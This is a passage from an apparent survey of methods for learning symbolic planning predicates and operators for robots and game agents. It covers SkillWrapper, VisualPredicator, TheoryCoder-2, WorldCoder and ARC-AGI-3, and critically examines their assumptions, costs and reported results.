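Yang and colleagues call a model correct if, for every skill, it identifies exactly the states where the skill works and the states where it has succeeded. These two sets of states are much like the start and end sets of Konidaris and colleagues. With a correct model, a planner finds a plan whenever one exists, and the plan works. The guarantee that the plan works does not cover states where two operators for the same skill apply and predict different effects.

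According to SkillWrapper's consistency theorem, the model agrees with every recorded attempt once no contrasting pairs remain. SkillWrapper learns each operator from a group of successes and keeps only preconditions that all of them met, so it can't wrongly predict failure for any of them. If it wrongly predicted success for a failed attempt, that attempt and one of the successes would form a contrasting pair. The labels needn't be correct, because the theorem covers only agreement with the labels the robot has. The theorem assumes that GPT-5 eventually finds a predicate for every pair. In practice, SkillWrapper deletes small groups of successes as probable noise, so the model no longer covers every success.

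The convergence theorem concerns attempts the robot hasn't made yet. In its simplest form, after K episodes the average error is at most ε with probability of at least

```
1 − |H| · e^(−K·ε)
```

where |H| is the number of models that SkillWrapper could possibly learn. The error therefore tends to zero as the robot collects more episodes. The theorem assumes that skills are deterministic, that the robot can see everything relevant and that every predicate label is correct.

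The formula gives no useful estimate of how many episodes are enough. On a Panda robot arm, SkillWrapper learned six predicates for five skills and five objects. With these numbers in the paper's upper bound on |H|, the guarantee begins only after more than 10⁷⁴ episodes. The error is also an average over the attempts the robot chooses to make, so a model with a small average error can still be wrong about states the robot seldom reaches.

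Real labels do not meet the theorem's condition. Yang and colleagues checked GPT-5's labels by hand and found 86.7% correct on the Panda and 98.5% correct on a robot with two Kuka arms. On the Panda, the labels were all correct for four predicates but only 60% correct for the other two, `gripper_empty` and `holding`. These errors caused all the planning failures there and came from one object, a sponge, possibly because its colour was too close to the background's.

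Wrong labels can also lead to unnecessary predicates. If GPT-5 overlooks the patty on the bun, the two stacking attempts look alike again, and SkillWrapper requests a new predicate even though it already has the right one.

### Against expert-written operators

Yang and colleagues used 50 problems in Robotouille. The 20 easy ones take up to seven steps, the 20 hard ones take up to 15, and for the other ten the correct answer is that no plan exists. The table gives averages over five runs.

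| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written operators | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without balance and coverage | 76.0% | 24.0% | 80.0% |
| Operators learned with the simulator's own predicates | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| Direct planning by a vision-language model | 46.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Predicates invented in batches | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |
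| Random choice of skills | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

The version that used the simulator's own predicates received perfect labels, and those predicates describe every state of the kitchen. But none of them represents whether an item has something on top of it, so the planner tried to pull items out from the bottom of a stack. SkillWrapper did better on hard problems, even with imperfect labels, because it had invented the missing predicate.

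The score for impossible problems can be misleading. The robot that chose skills at random scored 100% on them because it learned so few operators that it found almost no plans for any problem.

Inventing predicates in batches did badly because GPT-5 kept proposing them whether or not the model needed them, and the operators filled up with redundant preconditions. Yang and colleagues describe this version as their closest adaptation of pix2pred, but it lacks pix2pred's search guided by planning time. Athalye and colleagues had also already found that keeping every proposed predicate fails. The result therefore supports filtering in general more than it supports SkillWrapper's way of filtering.

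SkillWrapper has a milder form of the same problem. In one case, the extra predicate `on_cutting_board` split the recorded successes into groups too small to rule out accidental preconditions.

For the Panda, the researchers built three small training settings, each with some of the robot's five objects and fewer than ten possible abstract states. After one round in each, they moved the learned model to a setting with all five objects and 34 abstract states. In that setting, the planner needed an average of 4.0 plans per problem with SkillWrapper's model and 5.3 with the expert's. In the training settings, SkillWrapper solved 76.7% of problems and the expert's operators solved 66.7%. These results come from only five problems across the three training settings and five in the larger one, over three runs. GPT-5 also had to read the expert's predicates, and Yang and colleagues suggest that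 a model may read predicates better when it has worded them itself.

The experiments took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5 in total and cost $96.59. An open-weight model, Qwen3-VL, labelled images about as well as GPT-5 but was much less reliable at inventing predicates from a contrasting pair.

### Predicates written as programs

In SkillWrapper, a predicate is a sentence that GPT-5 judges against an image. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, had a vision-language model write each predicate as a Python function, which can itself query such a model. A simplified version of one is:

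```
def holding(state, robot, block):
    if fingers_open(state, robot):
        return False
    picture = state.crop(robot, block)
    return ask_model(f"{robot} is holding {block}", picture)
```

The first test uses the robot's own sensors, so the program queries the model only when the answer is in doubt. Functions can also use other predicates. In one test environment, a machine turns on only if two plates carry equal numbers of blocks. The learned predicate counts the blocks on each plate, including those resting on other blocks, and compares the totals.

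VisualPredicator begins with the predicates needed to state goals and with nearly empty operators. It plans for its training tasks, runs the plans and records which skills worked. If it solved no more tasks than in the previous round, it asks the vision-language model for new predicates. It always starts by asking for logical extensions of existing predicates, such as "nothing is on this block". After that, it uses one of two other prompts, which alternate from one round of invention to the next:

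- one shows states where a skill succeeded and states where it failed;
- the other shows images from before and after successful skills and asks what changed.

It then searches for a small set of predicates whose operators allow the skills that worked and exclude those that failed. Once it has enough successful plans, it switches to the planning-time score of Silver and colleagues.

Liang and colleagues also changed how the program learns preconditions. Suppose a robot has learned to make one cup of coffee, and each time it began to pour, the jug was full and in the coffee machine. Keeping every fact that was true in all the successes makes both facts preconditions, so with several cups the robot returns the jug to the machine before pouring each one, and the plan becomes almost twice as long. VisualPredicator instead looks for the shortest set of preconditions that still excludes the failures,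 and finds that the jug only has to be full.

This matters particularly for an agent that explores by planning. If a precondition is too loose, the agent tries the skill and learns from the failure. If it is too strict, the planner never proposes the attempt that would show that it is unnecessary.

The researchers tested the program in five simulated environments: covering targets with blocks, building towers, making coffee, covering targets when some blocks are too heavy to lift, and balancing plates. After training on 5 to 20 tasks, it solved nearly all of 50 new tasks with more objects, about as many as a planner with hand-designed predicates and operators. In one run of the coffee environment, the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero over eight rounds, and the program kept 9 of 46 candidate predicates.

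Liang and colleagues had to adjust the environments to suit the vision-language model. They had meant to mark heavy and light blocks by material, but the model couldn't reliably tell wood from metal, or black blocks from white ones, so they used red and green blocks. They also supplied the predicate for a full jug themselves. The results therefore show what the learning loop can do when the model can tell whether the predicates hold, and are weaker evidence for scenes where it can't.

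### Repairing a model one step at a time

SkillWrapper and VisualPredicator revise their models only after a batch of attempts. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its model after every step and uses no language or vision model. The agent receives each state as a list of facts and predicts the next state with logical rules. If something changes that no rule predicted, the agent adds every rule that could explain the change. If a rule predicts a change that doesn't happen, the agent deletes that rule.

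For a locked door, the candidate rules would include "toggling opens the door in front" and "toggling opens the door in front if the agent holds the key". A single failed attempt without the key eliminates the first rule and leaves the second. The agent doesn't need to work out which condition was missing, because the second rule was already a candidate.

When a rule needs a relation that the agent lacks, the agent uses a template to build a new predicate from existing ones. One template defines a relation between X and Y through a third thing, Z, that is related to both. Before storing the new predicate, the agent checks whether it already has an equivalent. In a MiniHack game where the agent must get past lava, it invented a predicate for moving and used it in the rules for changing position and for dying.

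By step 23 the model had settled at 43 clauses, of which 28 defined new predicates. The agent reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO first succeeded in episode 129 and began to converge around episode 300. The same model also worked on a larger grid without further learning, because its rules refer to neighbouring squares rather than coordinates.

The comparison with PPO favours the logical agent because people gave it suitable rule templates and concepts such as adjacency at the start. The evidence also comes from one deterministic game. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' method deletes a rule as soon as it makes a wrong prediction, so with a classifier that sometimes errs, one misreading could remove a correct rule.

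### When the difference is not in the picture

A contrasting pair of attempts helps only if the agent can observe a difference between them. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li et al., 2026) describes a robot that lifts one of two glued blocks. In one attempt the other block comes up with it, and in another the blocks separate, although the scenes look the same beforehand. The difference is how long the blocks have been touching. SkillWrapper would detect the conflict, but its prompt allows only predicates that someone could judge from the image, and none of these would distinguish the two attempts.

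EMPIRIC starts with a physics simulator that does not model glue. When no setting of the simulator's parameters explains what happened, a coding agent adds the missing mechanism in Python. For glue, this is a counter that adds up contact time and joins the blocks once the total passes a threshold, which the program estimates from the outcomes. The agent also writes predicates such as `Attached(a, b)` and uses them to check whether each step of a plan had the expected result. By default, it stops the plan if a step did not.

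### When an attempt cannot be undone

Trying to unlock a door without the key uses up one move. In the lava game, the agent failed its first episode and could apply what it learned only because the game restarted.

Yang and colleagues' two-armed robot worked with a knife, a jar of peanut butter and a slice of bread, and several of its actions were irreversible. It could not pick up the knife after dropping it on the table, put the jar down after lifting it, or clean the knife or the bread. If it drops the knife on the third of 15 attempts, every later attempt to scoop or spread fails for the same reason. The balance and coverage scores don't take this into account, and balance can even favour such a sequence because it counts predicted failures towards the target. SkillWrapper still overtook every method that Yang and colleagues compared it with, including the expert-written operators, within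 five rounds. The version without the two scores also did fairly well, probably because the irreversible actions left the robot with few choices.

EMPIRIC reduces the risk by trying plans in its own simulator before running them. It samples several sets of parameter values that fit the data so far, simulates each plan with every set, and prefers the plan that succeeds most often. It can also choose experiments by how much the predictions differ between sets. If half the sets predict that the blocks will hold and half predict that they will separate, one lift provides one bit of information, ignoring sensor noise. If all the sets predict the same outcome, the lift provides no information, so there is no reason to risk it.

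The robot could restart a training task but not a test task, and a burst balloon ended the episode. EMPIRIC solved every run in five simulated environments with fewer steps than the competing methods, though each run had only one test task. The method depends on a simulator that already has the right objects and shapes.

A predicate can also help a planner avoid a dead end. In one ExoPredicator prompt, Liang and colleagues give the language model a sequence of actions that a demonstrator wrongly expected to reach the goal, and ask the model for predicates that would show early on that the goal cannot be reached.

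*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures that a robot can learn to repair. When the paper's program, ReSYNC, fails to take a hammer out of a closed drawer, it uses reinforcement learning to find a skill that makes planning possible again, in this case pulling the drawer open. It then looks for a predicate that explains when the skill is needed. The recovery alone is consistent with both `IsOpen` and a useless alternative, "the hammer is in an open drawer". ReSYNC tells them apart by creating new situations in simulation, such as an open drawer with no hammer in it. Learning predicates without these extra situations lowered success by 10 to 36 percentage points in the first stage of training.

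On new combinations of familiar problems, ReSYNC succeeded 70% of the time on average. The advantage of predicates was clearest on a real robot that inserts Lego blocks into a tower. One block starts in the corner of a box, where the robot can't grip it properly. A robot that only reacts to failures tries the insertion first and then can't recover. With the learned predicates, the planner moves the block out of the corner before trying the insertion. Li and colleagues get these results with a simulator that the program can reset any number of times, and a person has to arrange the training tasks so that the right failures occur.

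## Learning abstractions in a language model's context

SkillWrapper and VisualPredicator request new predicates after the agent has tried something and failed. TheoryCoder-2, by Ahmed and colleagues, instead has a language model write a complete set of predicates and operators before the agent acts. The model's prompt contains a text version of the starting state and a few toy examples. The resulting key-and-door operators saved tokens on later levels, but it is harder to tell whether the model learned anything from the games or already knew what keys and doors do.

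### Writing PDDL from English

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model only to translate. A person writes the PDDL domain, GPT-4 turns an English description of a task into a problem file, a standard planner finds the plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

LLM+P's prompt includes one example from the same domain, an English problem with its problem file. Without the example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any of seven planning domains. With it, LLM+P found optimal plans for 90% of block-stacking tasks and 85% of tasks about storing crates, but for none of the floor-tiling tasks. The example mattered because it contained the domain's vocabulary. In one block-stacking task without the example, GPT-4 left out the fact that one block was on the table. It also wrote `empty` for an empty robot hand, where the example uses `arm-empty`, and a planner can't use a predicate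 that the domain file doesn't define.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the domain as well. GPT-4 wrote 41 actions, one at a time. Each prompt contained a description of the action, two example actions from block stacking, and the list of predicates GPT-4 had defined so far, which started empty. They then repeated the whole process with the full list, because a predicate invented for one action may be a missing precondition of an earlier one. For instance, GPT-4 might overlook that a cupboard can be shut until it has written the action for opening one.

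Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the 41 actions. Three were syntax errors, and the rest were factual, such as missing preconditions. GPT-4's description of picking up an object left out the condition that nothing is stacked on top, even when suitable predicates were already available. Silver and colleagues' block-stacking robot had also needed this condition, `NothingAbove`.

People then explained the errors in English, and GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. With the corrected domains, a planner solved 95% of household tasks and 100% of logistics tasks, compared with 15% and 0% when GPT-4 planned by itself. GPT-3.5 made over 350 errors and could not correct them all, so the approach depended heavily on which language model was used.

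### Learning the rules of a game

TheoryCoder-2 also descends from research on how people learn video games. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built EMPA, an agent that represents a game as a short program in VGDL, a language for describing Atari-style games. The program lists the kinds of object, what happens when two kinds touch, and when the player wins or loses. EMPA searches for the most probable program given what it has seen:

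```
p(program | states, actions)  ∝  p(states | program, actions) · p(program)
```

If the agent bumps into a locked door without a key and nothing happens, this lowers the probability of every program in which touching the door opens it. EMPA explores by bringing together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch, so it would try carrying a key to a door before receiving any reward for doing so.

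EMPA was compared with 300 people on 90 games, with learning efficiency measured by how many levels a player completed and in how few steps. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, higher or lower, on 79 games. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. *Reason to Play* (2026) still uses EMPA as a baseline when comparing language models with human players.

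EMPA starts with a lot of knowledge, since its rule language already includes pushing, destroying and picking up. The test games either came from a competition whose games are all written in VGDL or imitated those games. A correct or nearly correct program was therefore usually among EMPA's candidates. EMPA cannot learn a rule that its language cannot express.

Tang, Key and Ellis avoided this limit in WorldCoder by having a language model write the rules in Python. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes both the transition function, which predicts the next state, and the reward function. A planner then runs this code without calling the language model again.

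WorldCoder's program must reproduce the transitions recorded so far. It must also be optimistic, meaning that it predicts some sequence of actions will earn the reward. Suppose the agent has toggled the locked door several times without a key. The rule "toggling never opens this door" fits all the data, but a planner using it would find no way to reach the reward, so the optimism requirement excludes it. The rule "toggling opens the door if the agent carries the matching key" fits the same data and gives the agent a plan to test.

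Planning with the finished code needs no language-model calls, but writing the code can take many. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that agents often incur substantial cost by repeatedly writing, refining and querying such programs. WorldCoder also has no operators, so its planner works with single moves and raw states.

TheoryCoder, the direct predecessor of TheoryCoder-2, added the upper level. It planned over general operators such as "move to", and a language model wrote the Python code that connected them to a particular game. People wrote the operators by hand in PDDL, whereas TheoryCoder-2 has the language model write them too.

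### How TheoryCoder-2 works

TheoryCoder-2 receives the game's state as text, with a name and position for each object. From there it proceeds as follows:

1. It prompts the language model for a PDDL domain and a problem file. The prompt contains the raw state, a short description of the game and the toy examples.
2. It prompts for a Python classifier for each predicate in the domain.
3. It takes some random actions and prompts for a Python transition function, showing the model what each action changed.
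4. It plans on two levels, with a classical planner for the operators and a breadth-first search through the transition function for the moves.
5. If the real game departs from a prediction, the program adds the error to the prompt and requests a corrected function.
6. For the next game, the program can keep the domain file and request only a new problem file. If the game needs new operators, it puts the existing domain file in the prompt and asks for another.

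The transition function only has to be correct for the states that the plans pass through. Ahmed and colleagues print one for BabyAI that stops the agent at walls and closed doors but lets it walk through a key on the floor, which the game's description rules out. The mistake has no effect on a plan that goes around the key. If a plan crosses the key, the real agent doesn't move, and step 5 applies.

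The same function copies the outer dictionary of the state but not the lists inside it, so simulating "pick up" also changes the state that the search started from. Unless the planner makes a full copy first, the key will appear in the agent's hand on branches where the agent never picked it up.

### What the toy examples teach

One of the three toy domains in the prompt begins with an agent, an apple and vines. The vines stand directly between the agent and the apple, and there is an axe on the agent's other side. This is the domain's only operator, with shortened variable names:

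```
(:action eat
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (not (eaten ?a ?b))
  :effect (eaten ?a ?b))
```

The operator leaves out the vines, the axe and walking to the apple, so the example shows the language model that an operator should state a result and leave the route to the lower search. When the model applies the same pattern to the key-and-door room, it writes a `pickup` operator that turns "not holding" into "holding", without a separate step for going to the key. In Silver and colleagues' method, by contrast, an agent with a `go to key` skill gets a separate operator for it.

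The prompt's instructions also call for the most minimal files possible and forbid predicates that imply spatial relations, such as "from" or "to". The examples teach a naming rule by changing "unopened_black_jar" in the raw state to "black_jar" in the problem file, so that the name stays correct after somebody opens the jar. The toy domains can't have helped by describing the world realistically, since a comment in one of them gives eating an apple as the final goal although the state contains no apple.

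It is uncertain how much the examples contribute, because every version in the main comparison uses them. The closest evidence comes from a version that writes its abstractions and plans in ordinary language instead of code. In that version, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, often mixed low-level moves with the high-level operators, so the strict code format may help keep the two levels separate.

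LLM+P's example supplies the names that a person has already chosen for the domain, so someone must write a new example for every domain. TheoryCoder-2's examples supply only a pattern, and it uses the same three for every game.

### What it cost to learn

Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4o and o4-mini, both now old models. They compared TheoryCoder-2 with a copy that started each game with an empty library, a reasoning model that planned directly, and WorldCoder. Another baseline, which they call LLM+P, differs from Liu and colleagues' original because the language model also writes the domain file. On the harder games, the PDDL the model wrote often contained errors that made the plans invalid or the problem unsolvable.

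The 13 tasks come from two separate curricula. One runs from a labyrinth, a maze and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, to five BabyAI levels with keys and doors. The other has five levels of MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. The table gives tokens, added up from the results for each task:

| Tasks | TheoryCoder-2 | Empty library each time | Direct reasoning | LLM+P baseline | WorldCoder |
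|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, maze, Sokoban | 48,286 | 51,055 | 11,299 | 79,246 | 132,129 |
| Pick up a key; unlock a door | 41,704 | 41,704 | 8,110 | 70,660 | 115,951 |
| Three levels needing both skills | 6,943 | 134,917 | 120,724 | 155,596 | 359,905 |
| Five MiniHack levels | 24,596 | 40,565 | 17,093 | 137,805 | 70,309 |
| All 13 | 121,529 | 268,241 | 157,226 | 443,307 | 678,294 |

Two of these totals differ from those Ahmed and colleagues print. Their figure for direct reasoning is 157,206, a difference of only 20 tokens. Their figure for WorldCoder is 437,719, which omits two of the three combined levels. With those levels included, WorldCoder uses over five times as many tokens as TheoryCoder-2, not three and a half times as many. The printed total for the version that plans in ordinary language, 267,180, also omits rows. Including the MiniHack levels brings it to 342,113.

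Direct reasoning used fewer tokens than TheoryCoder-2 on seven of the 13 tasks: the three opening games, the two single-skill levels, and the first and last MiniHack levels. In the table, TheoryCoder-2 does better than direct reasoning only on the three combined levels, which also account for 87% of what it saved by keeping its library between games.

The payback for the key-and-door skills is easy to work out:

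```
extra cost of learning both skills    41,704 − 8,110  =  33,594
saved on the first combined level     40,960 − 1,961  =  38,999
```

On the first level that needed both skills, the library saved enough tokens to make up for those used to build it, because that level was hard for direct reasoning. If every later task had been as easy as picking up a key, which took direct reasoning 2,405 tokens, the library would have saved about 440 tokens per task and needed about 76 more tasks to make up the difference. Anyone considering such a library should therefore first measure how many tokens direct reasoning uses on the kinds of tasks they expect.

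TheoryCoder-2's overall token saving depends on the second combined level, which no agent solved. Without that level, the totals become 119,001 tokens for TheoryCoder-2 and 107,253 for direct reasoning. However, only TheoryCoder-2 solved both of the other combined levels. Direct reasoning failed at least one of them, so some of its tokens produced no solution. TheoryCoder-2's advantage is therefore clearer in the tasks it solved than in the tokens it used. Planning was also faster, since o4-mini with high reasoning effort often took about three minutes to answer on a combined level, while the classical planner typically finished within a second.

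In MiniHack, TheoryCoder-2 learned a "move to" operator in a small room and used no tokens on the next three levels, which included one with traps and one with a monster. WorldCoder also used none on those levels. Learning a new rule about traps or monsters would have required tokens, so TheoryCoder-2 must have completed the levels with the rules it learned in the first room. This shows that it can reuse rules without spending more tokens, but it's weak evidence that it can adapt to new dangers.

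### Recall or invention

The main objection to TheoryCoder-2 is that GPT-4o and o4-mini were trained on many texts about keys and doors, so they may have recalled `holding` and `unlock` from training. The games' raw state also includes an entry called `agent_carrying` and door names such as `locked_blue_door`, which closely match two of the predicates. The game description states the rules for keys and, for the hardest MiniHack level, explains step by step how to fire a wand at a minotaur and from what distance. The `attack` operator that TheoryCoder-2 wrote for that level usefully combines several actions, but the model did not have to discover them.

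Ahmed and colleagues found that the language model wrote adequate abstractions for all their games after seeing only the initial state, but they expect less familiar environments to need trial and error. TheoryCoder-2 uses trial and error to correct its Python function, but its prompt for PDDL doesn't include failed attempts.

Changing a rule would show the difference. In the key-and-door room, for example, a yellow key could open only red doors, and a red key only yellow ones. Before acting, a model that relies on familiar rules would assume that keys open doors of the same colour, so the planner would send the agent to the yellow door with the yellow key. The toggle would fail and the program would correct its transition function, but the abstract plan would still be wrong. The lower search would then have to find, without help from the plan, that the agent should drop the yellow key, fetch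 the red one and return, which is the long search that the operators were supposed to avoid. Renaming the objects to meaningless labels and removing the description would test whether the model can find `holding` without hints from names.

Recall helps when the domain is familiar. A household robot benefits if its language model has already learned that cupboards open. But recalled knowledge can be incomplete, as when GPT-4 omitted a condition for stacked objects, and a familiar name can lead a model to recall the wrong rule.

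A test of whether a model can discover rules must also separate discovery from planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) runs games with hidden rules both with and without the rules in the prompt. If a model succeeds only when it has the rules, discovery was the obstacle. One game was never beaten even with the rules in the prompt, so failure on it is weak evidence about discovery. The paper also describes five text games that imitate ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzles, to test how hard the puzzles would be if models didn't have to interpret images. The text games don't copy the puzzles' logic exactly because some of it is spatial.

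### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best current test of the objection. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI series to resist memorisation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every task in the original version was unique and came with only a handful of examples, so neither memory nor large amounts of training data would provide the answer. The third version replaces fixed puzzles with games.

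At each turn the agent sees one or more 64 by 64 coloured grids and a list of available actions, such as directions, clicks or undo. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) stresses that the agent isn't told what the objects represent, what the actions do to them, or what completes a level. The observation contains no named predicates such as `agent_carrying` or `locked_blue_door`. Levels of the same game share rules, but later levels add new ones, so the agent has to carry over what it has learned.

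The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number that first-time human players needed. According to *VISTA* (2026), a completed level earns 100% if the agent matches the human count and up to 115% if it needs fewer actions. Solutions that take more actions earn partial credit, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Later levels count for more, and completing only some levels caps the score for the game. An agent therefore can't do well by trying actions at random until something works.

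Scores have risen fast. ARC Prize's *Results* page, maintained by the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 had 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Smaller models remain far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in October. A cheap model chosen to write predicates may therefore lack the largest models' ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

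ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, one of these models, wrote notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. In one game, the notes included `extend8 to3; retract10 to2`, a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. In another, a note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, whether it is carrying anything, and its direction. The last two are much like `HandEmpty` and a facing predicate, but nobody had given the model a list of predicates or a PDDL example. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median for human players who had completed the level.

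When Astra could also run code, it wrote its own world models. For a maze game with guards, it started with `maze_solver.py`, added combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and moving patrols in `patrol_solver.py`, and used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened. WorldCoder and TheoryCoder-2 needed a similar loop to be built around their models.

Other developers still build that loop deliberately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, which can have a separate builder write an executable world model and test it for errors. In July 2026 it scored 100% on the public games, for $2,986. Developers can study those games while they build their systems, so the score isn't comparable with results on games that ARC Prize keeps back. Another entry, Ryan Brown's Retrodict, requires every proposed rule to reproduce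 the recorded history before the agent uses any actions on it, much as WorldCoder does.

Astra's results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only recall rules, but weaker evidence that a model can invent concepts unlike any it has met. ARC Prize builds its games only from "core knowledge priors", basic ideas such as objects, movement and goals that people have without special training. Astra had to find out which familiar ideas, such as carrying something or facing west, applied to an unlabelled grid and how they combined. This is also the main difficulty in most planning problems, where the useful predicates are usually ordinary concepts that have to be chosen and given the right conditions.

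The model's score also depended heavily on how it stored its abstractions. In the standard test setup, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and it scored at most 62.7%. In a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and used fewer tokens on the games it solved in both setups. The written notes evidently left out much of what the model was using. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a library that people can read and correct, since they can't read or correct hidden reasoning.

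The abstractions in these tests were also specific to single games. Astra extended its maze solver as new dangers appeared, but ARC Prize describes a separate set of tools for each game and does not report Astra reusing one game's tools in another.

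## Counting what people still supply by hand

People wrote TheoryCoder-2's initial prompt, which describes the goal of the game and gives a few simple examples. They also decided how to encode each game's state as text and in what order the agent would meet the games. Ahmed and colleagues write that the prompt was the only input they had to engineer by hand. Anyone judging a claim that a system needs no hand-engineered predicates should therefore list everything that people gave it.

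The table does this for six systems. "Given" means that the robot could already carry out the skills before learning began.

| System | State | Skills | Starting predicates | Goals | Examples | Order of training tasks | Pretrained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Named numbers for each object, exact simulator | Given | Those that state goals | Goal predicates | 50–200 demonstrations | None needed | None |
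| pix2pred | Images, a written description of each object | Given, with meaningful names | 1–10 per task | Starting predicates | 3–12 demonstrations | None needed | Vision-language model |
| VisualPredicator | Images, object types and positions | Given, with a success signal | Usually those that state goals | Goal predicates | 5–20 tasks to practise on | None needed | Vision-language model |
| SkillWrapper | Images, typed objects | Given, with a success signal | None | A state to reach, seen as an image | 75 attempts in most experiments | None needed | GPT-5 |
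| TheoryCoder-2 | Text listing named objects and positions | None, only basic moves | None | English, which the model turns into PDDL | Three toy PDDL domains | Similar games together, easy before hard | GPT-4o |
| Li and colleagues (no language model) | Object features or 3D points | Given | Those that state goals, and any that never change | Goal predicates | 500 or 2,000 demonstrations | None needed | None |

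Konidaris and colleagues had already started without predicates in 2018 and did so without a language model, but they needed thousands of labelled examples to train their classifiers. Pretraining probably explains part of why pix2pred needed 12 or fewer demonstrations while Li and colleagues needed 500, since a vision-language model's training data already includes many lids and erasers. The two systems were tested on different tasks, so we can't tell from the table how large that part is.

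Yang and colleagues published their own comparison of nine methods on six properties. SkillWrapper is ticked for all six, although one of them, assuming a fully visible and deterministic world, is a limitation. The comparison leaves out skills, object types and success signals, which SkillWrapper needs. Yang and colleagues fairly describe goal predicates and training tasks as "substantial prior knowledge". They also write that methods such as pix2pred do not invent the predicates needed to describe what a skill changes, but this is too strong. In two of pix2pred's burger tasks, the `Cook` skill has only one effect, the predicate `cooked`, which pix2pred invented.

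### A door that changes its name

The choice of state representation can decide whether a system learns a correct classifier, as it did for TheoryCoder-2's doors. While Ahmed and colleagues recorded a door's condition in its name, opening a door removed one entry from the state and added another:

```
before    {"locked_blue_door": [(3, 2)], ...}
after     {"open_blue_door":   [(3, 2)], ...}
```

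A PDDL plan needs one name for the door from start to finish. If a classifier looks up the original name after the door has opened, it finds nothing. A function that wrongly assumes open doors vanish from the state might look like this:

```
def is_open(state, door):
    return door not in state
```

The function returns true when `locked_blue_door` is missing from the game's list, which is correct just after the agent unlocks the door. If the agent then shuts the door, the game lists it as `closed_blue_door`, so the function still returns true and the planner treats a shut door as open.

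The encoding that worked keeps one name for the door and stores its condition as attributes:

```
{"blue_door": {"at": (3, 2), "closed": False, "locked": False}}

def is_open(state, door):
    return not state[door]["closed"]
```

Only the state had changed, not the learning method. But the new attributes are themselves predicates that people wrote, and the language model only had to read one and reverse it.

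Object names can also give a learner information. The BabyAI prompt and the learned transition function in the paper's appendix still use the old encoding, and the prompt has to specify that `locked_blue_door` turns into `open_blue_door`. The function takes the second word of the door's name, "blue", and checks whether the agent is carrying `blue_key`. The naming scheme therefore gave TheoryCoder-2 the relation `fits`, which Silver and colleagues' grammar could not express.

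### What names and types give away

Athalye and colleagues' method needs a short description, such as "blue mop" or "small round coffee table", that clearly identifies each relevant object in the images. On the real robot, a person writes these descriptions by hand for each new task, which the researchers say can be time-consuming. In simulation, they used an object detector to label the objects in each image, and found these labels critical.

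pix2pred also needs skills whose names describe what they do. The vision-language model sees these names when it proposes predicates, and several of the predicates that pix2pred selected closely follow them:

```
skill                          selected predicate
Cook                           cooked
Chop                           chopped
CloseLid                       LidClosed
PlaceJugInMachine              JugInMachine
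PlaceInsideWasteValveRegion    InsideWasteValveRegion
```

The predicate `IsEraser` may have a similar origin, since the full name of the wiping skill is `WipeAndContinueHoldingEraser`. Whoever named these skills chose part of the vocabulary. pix2pred still had to learn the preconditions, such as that a patty must be on the grill before the robot cooks it, and predicates such as `IsPlastic` match no skill name. Renaming the skills `skill_1`, `skill_2` and so on would show how much the names contribute. Athalye and colleagues' ablations remove parts of the method but keep the names.

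The number of starting predicates also varies between pix2pred's tasks. For making coffee, people supplied ten and pix2pred added three. For burgers, they supplied between five and eight, and pix2pred added two or three. For the juicer task, they supplied five and pix2pred added twelve. Some of the supplied predicates already contain abstractions that a system might otherwise have to learn. One burger predicate is true only when a patty is above a bun and is cooked, so a person had already defined "cooked" in order to state the goal. Another, `Clear`, is true when nothing is on top of an object. SkillWrapper had to invent nearly the same predicate in its burger kitchen.

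Supplied predicates are also easy to overlook. In pix2pred's kettle task, both learned operators require that a particular knob controls a particular burner. The paper doesn't list that relation among its starting predicates or its learned ones, so people presumably supplied it.

SkillWrapper has no starting predicates, but it gets similar information from object types. Its skills and predicates take arguments of types such as `pickupable`, `openable` and `utensil`. A type is in effect a single-object predicate whose truth value never changes. GPT-5 may not propose `is_graspable`, but the `pickupable` type already provides much the same information.

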